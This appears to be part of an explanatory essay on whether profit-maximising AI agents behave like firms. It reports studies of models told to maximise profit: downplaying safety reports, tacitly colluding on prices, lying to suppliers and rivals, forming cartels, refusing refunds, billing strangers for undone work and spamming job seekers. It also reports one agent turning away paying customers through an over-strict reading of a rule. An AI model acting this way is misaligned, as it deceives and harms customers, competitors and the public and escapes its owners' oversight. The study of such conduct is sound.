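| Fails its owner or operator | A manager buys a company plane that costs the shareholders more than it is worth to anyone | A hiring program whose developer wanted to avoid racial bias infers race from names and addresses |
| Serves its owner or operator but harms others | Managers choose a polluting plan because the shareholders want the extra profit | A recommendation system increases engagement, as its operator wanted, and also increases political polarisation |

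Stross and Chiang are mainly concerned with harm to others, while agency theory mainly deals with managers' failures to serve owners. Solving one problem can make the other worse. If managers became perfectly loyal to shareholders who cared only about money, pollution might increase. Likewise, if an operator had bad intentions, an AI system that did exactly what the operator wanted would be more dangerous than a less obedient one.

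Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it to the agent, and having the agent act on it. Companies can fail at each step. Shareholders may disagree about pollution, a bonus may reward this year's profit when the owners want long-term value, and managers who understand the goal may still misjudge an investment. An agent also needs freedom to use its greater skill or knowledge, and it can misuse that freedom.

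Finance executives said they would delay valuable projects to avoid missing an earnings forecast, although their answers did not suggest that they were maximising earnings or anything else simple. A proxy such as earnings can therefore distort decisions even when the people making them are not maximisers. Developers who reward an AI system for a measurable result should expect similar distortions, especially if the system is good at finding ways to improve the measure.

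The remedies may not carry over so easily. Economists usually take an employee's goals as given and ask how to reward good behaviour, whereas AI developers try to shape the goals themselves. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is smaller than it looks, since managers also try to inspire their staff, and programmers often have to work around software they cannot change. But pay in shares works only on someone who wants money, and the threat of prison only on someone who wants to be free. On the other hand, developers can test an AI system thousands of times in the same situation before giving it any power, which no board can do with a chief executive.

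Companies and AI systems may also raise similar problems of blame. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company but, as List recounts, the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and argues that treating the company itself as responsible can help close it. AI systems could create similar gaps if they cause harm even when their developers and operators have all been careful.

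Fining a company costs its owners money, and they can replace the managers, whereas fining an AI system that owns nothing penalises nobody. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody else has agreed in advance to accept liability for them.

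## How AI systems behave when told to maximise profit

Developers can give an AI agent a single quantity to maximise, chosen by one person and written into its instructions. No large company has such a goal. An agent that did nothing but raise that quantity would fit the textbook model of the firm better than any real firm does. Researchers have tested how language models respond to such instructions by having them judge company reports, set prices and run shops.

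### A profit mandate and ambiguous safety reports

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) measures how one paragraph about profit changes a model's judgement of risk. Eight language models, each from a different developer, played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one report and decided how serious the problem was and whether the board needed to know. One report showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. The others were about near-misses on the third shift and a cleaning product on the boundary between two hazard categories. In every report, a company expert gave a reassuring explanation.

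The 3,600 trials tested eight models 50 times on each combination of three reports and three versions of the instructions. The first version left out the company's objective. The second added the sentence "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and a warning against both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. The third kept these additions and gave the cost of each kind of mistake.

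| | No stated objective | Maximise profitability | Maximise profitability, with the costs of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in answers that dismissed the risk | | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

Since nothing else differed between the versions, the added paragraph must have caused the 13.9-point fall in reports to the board. But the effect varied widely between models. The rate of dismissing the risk rose by over 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. All eight models are well behind today's best. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

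A separate experiment on four models tried other objectives and removed the warning about mistakes. An objective that mentioned only safety changed the dismissal rate by 0.6 points, compared with 8.3 for profit. In So's view, this shows that the models were not simply following instructions, because a safety objective should then have made them more cautious. However, the assistant's standing instructions already required it to report worrying safety trends to the board, so a safety objective may have added little.

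The same experiment gives little reason to blame profit in particular. Growth and efficiency objectives each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and an objective about serving stakeholders raised them by 6.4. The differences between objectives are small enough to be chance. Almost any business objective seems to have made the models more likely to accept the expert's reassurance.

The experiment also cannot show that the models were maximising profit. If an investigation costs 10,000 and removes a 2% chance of an accident costing 1 million, it prevents an average loss of 20,000, so a profit maximiser would investigate. The share of the models' written reasoning that used profit as an argument for telling the board fell from 56% without the mandate to 46% with it, while the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. Nobody calculated which recommendation would have earned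 the company more, and because the reports were ambiguous by design, nobody can say which answers were wrong.

No human managers did the same task. Most of the finance executives that Graham and colleagues surveyed said they would cut spending on things like maintenance to meet an earnings target, so people also compromise to meet financial goals. We don't know whether they do so more or less than these models.

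### Setting prices against a rival

Pricing is a cleaner test, because researchers can calculate the most profitable price. Suppose two shops sell the same drink. Each earns 100 a week if both charge 2, and 150 if both charge 3. If only one charges 2, it earns 180 and the other earns 40. An owner who cared only about this week's profit would charge 2 whatever the other shop charged. If both shops were charging 3, an owner who expected a price cut to start a price war would stay at 3, because cutting the price would gain 30 once and lose 50 in every later week.

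In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other over many rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, and the agents could not message each other. The agents still settled on prices well above the competitive level. Further analysis suggested they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

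A far-sighted profit maximiser might choose high prices in this setting, but the agents' prices also depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents warned against undermining profitability charged more than agents told that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Both groups had the same objective and faced the same customers, so true maximisers should have ended up with similar prices.

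### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses a longer task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which models ran a simulated vending machine. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered.

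In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In an "arena" version, several models sell from the same location and can make deals with one another. The table lists balances from the solo version and conduct from both, as Andon Labs (2026) reported them in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

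| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but considered and rejected collusion about thirty times |

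These models are much better at the task than predecessors such as Grok 4.3, which averaged $35. They are still far from the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The new supplier matched the invented price.

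TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and Futurism quotes its reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!"

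This behaviour evidently depends on a model's training as well as its financial objective. GPT-6 Astra had the same objective, made the most money and never lied. The Claude models also differ from one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' misconduct, although it still fixed prices occasionally. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, its successor in the tests, again lied to suppliers and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

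Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs attributes this to how long Opus 4.8 reasoned rather than to its honesty. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned so long that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often, and it did better when it reasoned less.

The wording of the instructions may also encourage misconduct. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and few boards give a chief executive such a single-minded instruction. The suppliers and customers are simulated, and a model that suspects this may treat lying to them as part of a game.

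### Real shops and real money

Tests with real money have produced less ruthless behaviour and less profit. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It was told that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money.

Some of its mistakes are hard to reconcile with any wish for profit:

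- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid for them.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days.

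Claude was told to make a profit, but it often pleased people instead. Anthropic suspects that training it to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Wall Street Journal reporters later exploited the same weakness in another AI-run vending machine by talking it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

More recent models are harder to talk into discounts, but they can still lose money in other ways. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Reckless profit maximising might explain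 the fake invoices, but it would not explain why most of the models chose to sleep for much of the time. One of them, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money over 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes how differently the three went about it:

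- GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent little on advertising, and it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers.
- Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but its advertising cost more than it brought in, and it lost $203 per business. It refused to enter a false date of birth on a form.
- Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business. It twice made up dates of birth and promised customers things it did not yet have.

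A business that never opened would have made more profit than any of the 15. This result reflects the measure as much as the models. A 77-hour profit target penalises investment even more than an annual one does, because it counts advertising and website costs immediately but leaves out sales to customers who come back in January. Astra's caution may have been the right response to that target, but it would be a poor way to build a company.

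Results from physical shops are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business was booming at an AI-run café in Stockholm two weeks after it opened. Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco, however, was short of customers and losing money in September. Many new shops run by people also fail, and neither case included a similar human-run shop for comparison.

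### Whether competition would make AI-run companies coherent

Businesses that lose money usually close. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this pressure, together with the incentives of the AI systems in charge, would give AI-run companies coherent goals even if nobody designed them that way.

They propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary corporation, it would be a legal person. It would act by means of a secure digital key, and the law would treat anything a system did with that key as the company's own act. The argument then has four steps:

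1. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on. The company holds them.
2. The system with the main key therefore has good reason to share full control only with systems that have the same goals. It can give others narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100.
3. Some systems will misjudge whom to trust. If two systems with full control want different things, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does. The company runs out of money and computing power, and closes.
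4. The companies still in business are mostly those whose controlling systems agree.

Suppose a travel company has $1,000, and one of its systems tries to send a client to Istanbul while another tries to send the same client to Copenhagen. If both systems have full control, the whole $1,000 is at risk. If the Copenhagen system can spend only $100, the company can survive the conflict.

This argument supports coherence, but not profit as the goal. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a system that wants to help its users and improve the lives of farm animals. Its company, like any other firm, would only have to earn enough to survive. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms that maximised their value were the ones certain to fail. The systems' shared goals may also differ from the owner's. If every system in a company agreed to neglect its owner, the company would be perfectly coherent, but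 the owner would have a serious agency problem.

The argument also needs several assumptions:

- **The systems already have stable goals.** Arbel and colleagues treat this as true by definition, because they define an agent as something that acts to promote particular goals. Claudius, with its returning discounts, would barely qualify.
- **A company that runs out of money loses its power to act.** This fails if owners or investors keep adding funds, or if a system can get computing power elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered companies, whose contracts a court would enforce.
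- **Incoherence costs more than rivals' mistakes do.** Arbel and colleagues write that ordinary firms already face the same selection. But ordinary firms live with conflicting departments for decades, and retail chains have given up millions of dollars a year through uniform prices. If selection among AI-run companies is no stricter, many incoherent ones will survive.
- **Companies differ enough for competition to choose between them.** If most of them run on the same few models, they may share the same faults. Anthropic warns that agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons.

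Selection could work faster on AI-run companies than on human-run ones, because AI-run companies could trade around the clock and their software is easy to copy. This is speculation for now, since no A-corps exist and Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human.

### How these agents differ from firms

| | Large listed company | AI agent in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | Nobody alone: owners, directors, the law and investors all influence it | Whoever writes the instructions, although training adds other aims |
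| Is it written down? | In part, and the documents disagree | Yes, usually in a sentence or two, but the trained habits are not |
| Can members refuse? | Yes, and each person decides separately | The model can, but often no one else is involved |
| What is the measure? | Profit, earnings per share, market value and others | Cash or profit over a short, fixed period |

On the first two points, the agents look much more like single-quantity optimisers than companies do, because nobody has to reconcile the wishes of thousands of shareholders or guess which of seven goals in a letter matters most. But Claudius's discounts and Fable 5.2's refusal to give a false date of birth show that the instruction only partly determines how a model behaves.

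A chief executive who wants to fix prices usually needs help from staff, who may refuse, but when one model runs the whole business, the only internal check is its own judgement. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected price-fixing, while Opus 5 took part in it in every arena game it played. More copies of Opus 5 would probably not have helped, because they would have had much the same inclinations.

None of these tests uses market value, since the agents' businesses have no shares. The agents therefore face no pressure to impress investors, but they also have one less reason to consider the future. Opus 5 paid out only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. If a listed company treated its customers like that, its share price might fall as soon as investors found out, because they would expect it to lose sales for years. An agent's score is final at the end of the year, so sales lost after that don't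 affect it. Under the Vending-Bench 2 rules, the agent should not restock in the final days either, because spending $100 on drinks that would sell for $150 the following month would lower its score by $100. An owner who planned to keep the machine would want the agent to buy them.
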